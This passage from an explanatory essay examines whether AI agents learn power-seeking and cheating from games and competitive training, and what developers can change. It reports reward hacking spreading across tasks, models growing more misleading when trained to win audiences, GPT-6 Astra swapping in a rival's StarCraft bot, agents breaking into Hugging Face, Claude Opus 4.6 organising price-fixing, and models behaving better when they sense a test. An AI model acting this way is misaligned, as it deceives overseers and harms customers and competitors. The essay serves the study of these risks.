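The trained models did cheat more on tasks they had not seen, including a chess game against the engine Stockfish, but they often missed easy opportunities to cheat when a task looked unfamiliar. The team's best guess was that the models had learned a set of tricks without changing in character, though it could not rule out that longer or better training would have changed them more. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the team trained them directly on examples of bad code.

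Other studies also suggest that cheating spreads to a limited extent that depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning on one set of exploits made GPT-OSS models use new exploits more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four small "vulnerability games", in which a model could, for example, overstate its confidence in an answer or change its own score. The exploits carried over to other tasks "in structured but limited ways", and some were harder to remove when the model had learned them from reward than when it had copied them from another model.

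There is therefore good evidence that a model rewarded for cheating will cheat at similar tasks, but much weaker evidence that it will turn against people in general. Anthropic's result may depend on its models, on what their training data included about cheating, or on details of training that outsiders can't see. Failed attempts to reproduce the result are also less likely to be published than successful ones.

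### Training to win customers, votes and attention

Companies have an ordinary reason to train models to compete, since models that write better advertisements earn them more money. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies what happens to a model's honesty when it is trained for this kind of success. The title refers to competitive gains that come with worse conduct.

El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. The model wrote competing messages, and twenty simulated people with different personalities, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Training then taught the model to write more like the winning message. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou instructed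 the models to stay truthful throughout and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table shows results for the second method.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
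| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, but usually by a small amount. The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. For example, it lists a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% for the model that made the 6.3% gain.

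It is less clear that the models misled people because it helped them win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, and Llama's posts won more often while containing less disinformation. Training may have made the models write more freely, with more invented detail as a side effect. A control model trained on messages picked at random would show how much of the rise in misleading content comes from the extra training alone.

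The simulated customers also had no way to punish a lie. They chose between two pitches and never received the product, so they could not return it or leave a bad review. Their preference partly carried over to human participants, who compared Llama's pitches from before and after training and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. But the participants also judged only the pitches. If a sale counted only after a customer had kept the product for a month, the same training might reward accuracy.

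These tests covered the tasks the models had trained on, so they don't show whether a model that learned to oversell headphones would also mislead the shop that employed it.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that later training will remove what agents learn from competition, though its setting is very simple. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to find something else. When the agents later had to choose between unfamiliar objects, they still favoured features of their first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. If both goals shared a feature, the agents came to favour it even more and developed less preference for new ones.

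If language models learn in a similar way, one that learned to beat rivals before it learned to help customers could keep some preference for beating rivals. Results from mazes with coloured shapes are weak evidence about language models, but researchers could easily reverse the order of the two kinds of training and see whether a model's behaviour changes.

### A borrowed StarCraft bot

A language model that writes code has more freedom to cheat than an agent limited to legal moves. In StarSkirmish, a contest created by Kai McPheeters, each model gets an hour to write a bot that plays the original StarCraft. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was struggling against Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Astra downloaded Stardust, which McPheeters identified as the top-rated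 human-written bot, and tried to use it in place of its own.

McPheeters restored Astra's code and let it carry on. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes posts from two days later in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid a record of no wins and 1,000 losses, and then reported that it couldn't.

The headline of Kotzer (2026), *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, gives frustration as the motive. The news reports contain no reasoning from Astra that supports this. A simpler explanation is that Astra needed a bot that won, and Stardust was far better than anything it could write in an hour. Two weeks later, when McPheeters tested nine models against a fixed set of opponents, Astra came first overall but won only 7% of its games against Stardust and two other leading bots.

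Some borrowing is normal in this contest. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published after the incident, describes rules under which models start with the source code of three demonstration bots and two standard libraries. If the earlier contest had similar rules, Astra may have misjudged how much it could take. But the licence for *Stardust* forbids entering modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without the author's written consent. The project's description states this restriction, so an agent that had read it would have had a clear reason to ask first.

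The incident is closer to reward hacking than to power-seeking. Astra took something useful that the task did not offer, but the reports don't describe any attempt to keep control of it or to hinder the other competitors. Viewers would naturally have assumed that Astra had written its own entry, but the reports don't mention any attempt to hide where the bot came from, so it is uncertain whether Astra meant to deceive anyone.

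The later rules turn off internet access. This prevents a repeat but also means that a clean run no longer shows that a model would choose not to download Stardust if it could.

Agents have also violated the rules in work with far higher stakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how their evaluation would score them.

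### How much open-ended work resembles a game

The likelihood of power-seeking in open-ended work should vary with the job, even if the agent stays the same, because only some jobs involve competition. A model that summarises a report has no rival to weaken and nothing to conquer, but an agent that bids for advertising space competes with others for a fixed supply, much like the apple-picking agents.

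Extra resources can help an agent even when it has no rival. One of the unfamiliar tasks in the July 2026 study let a model speed up its calculations by taking more processors than it should have had. GPT-OSS increasingly exploited the task as its training in cheating continued, but it also found a method that needed no extra processors, computing the answers before the timer started. The usefulness of extra processors here is consistent with the theoretical argument that resources serve many goals, but the other method shows that a shortcut may serve the goal better.

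Business simulations have more of the features that made agents fight in games. In Vending-Bench Arena, built by the company Andon Labs, several language models run vending machines at the same location. They compete for the same customers, can email and trade with each other, and are each scored on how much money they have at the end. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had organised its rivals into fixing prices.

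Counting attacks on rivals would miss this, because the rivals gained too. Cooperation between players in Welfare Diplomacy made everybody better off, because the game had no one in it except the players, but in a market the players can cooperate at the expense of their customers. Anyone who uses such simulations to look for dominance therefore has to count harm to people who are not competing, as well as to competitors.

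The simulation still differs from a real shop. It has no competition authority to fine the cartel, and in a real firm, managers would usually see the emails. A model may also detect that it is in a business game and disregard the customers' interests. To test whether the incentive caused the price-fixing, a researcher could give each model a share of the group's total profit, or tell it to charge customers a fair price, and change nothing else.

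### What developers can change

The wording of a goal is the easiest thing to change. In League and Dawson's border crisis and in Shi's settlement, agents behaved worse when their stated goal was to prevail over others. A company that tells a purchasing agent to get the lowest price "whatever it takes" risks similar behaviour. The company could instead ask for a price below a stated limit that the supplier accepts without being misled. This tells the agent when it has done enough and limits how it may get there.

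Prompting a model to behave well may not be enough if its training encourages the opposite. El and Zou's models became more misleading with training, even though their prompts asked for the truth. Penalties during training are more effective. In the MACHIAVELLI text games, penalties removed most of the excess power-seeking and lowered scores only slightly.

Developers should also be careful about measuring an agent's success relative to rivals. Suppose a price cut would cost a shop 100 dollars of profit and cost its competitor 300. An agent that maximises the shop's profit will leave the price alone, but one that maximises the shop's lead over its competitor will cut it, because the lead grows by 200 dollars. The second agent has a reason to harm the competitor even when doing so costs its owner money. Contests between sales agents, or between copies of a model in training, can create this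 incentive without anybody intending it.

An agent with an absolute target can still have reasons to attack. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player scored only its own total, but the exploiter still gained by conquest. A shop that needs 1,000 sales can gain by taking customers from the shop next door. But unlike a shop that has to outsell its neighbour, it has no motive to hurt that shop when doing so wouldn't increase its own sales.

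Enforcement matters wherever agents make agreements. The threat of sanctions gave Diplomacy agents that made contracts an incentive to keep nearly all of them. In business, software could similarly check each proposed action against a shared record of agents' promises before the agent acts. Cicero's planner did not check its moves against its promises in this way.

However, punishment deters cheating only if the agent expects it, and an agent trained where cheating went unpunished may not. Enforcing promises can also protect harmful agreements, for example by making a price-fixing cartel more stable, so somebody has to decide which promises deserve protection.

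The hardest problem is whether an agent can tell a game from real work. If permission given in training keeps cheating from spreading, developers have a reason to label tasks honestly and say when bluffing or exploiting a flaw is acceptable. But an agent that has learned to behave differently under such a label may do so even when someone has described a real negotiation as a game. The agent could also mistake one for the other on its own. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment that certain contexts still trigger, so a model might pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a task resembles its training.

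A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Golechha and colleagues added various sentences to the prompt of a model that had learned to cheat, then tested it again. Sentences suggesting a test reduced its misconduct more than sentences asking it to behave well. When the model explicitly reasoned that it was taking a test, the judge rated all of its responses as aligned. They examined only two models, with small samples, and are not confident in the effect. If it is real, any evaluation that looks like a test will give overly favourable results. Developers could compare a model's misconduct rate in obvious tests with its rate in logs of ordinary work, and treat a large gap as a warning even if both rates are low.

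### Do games exaggerate the danger?

Games give agents unusually strong reasons to seek power, because their rules often require conquest or lying, or reward escalation. Actions in a game don't lead to real bankruptcy or prison, and a model may be playing a role it has read about. Most office work lacks these conditions. If a model's misconduct depends on them, the rate measured in games will greatly overstate how often it happens elsewhere.

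The results on training give this view some support. Even models that had learned to cheat at dozens of coding tasks, where no game rules allowed it, mostly limited their cheating to similar tasks. Diplomacy's rules allow bluffing, so it would be surprising if models that learned to bluff there carried the habit further.

Games also leave out things that would make power-seeking more dangerous. An agent playing France can't copy itself, change how the game is scored or buy another computer. A coding agent may be able to do some of these things, and the StarSkirmish incident shows that a model may try such an option when it is losing. Other players usually watch for treachery because the rules lead them to expect it, but a customer or colleague may be as unsuspecting as GPT-4's players were in Welfare Diplomacy.

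Game agents may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Today's results may not hold for more capable models, since larger models have generally become more misaligned than smaller ones when trained on insecure code. A deployed agent can also make thousands of decisions a day for months, so a rare fault has many more chances to appear than in twenty games.

Games may exaggerate how often agents will seek power, because they supply motives that most jobs lack. They are less likely to exaggerate how much damage an agent could do, because that depends on what the agent can access, which games severely restrict. A peaceful record in Diplomacy should therefore do little to reassure a company that gives an agent access to its bank account and computers. The company would learn more by giving the agent the same permissions in a copy of its own systems, setting a target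 that is hard to meet honestly, and seeing what the agent does when it falls behind.
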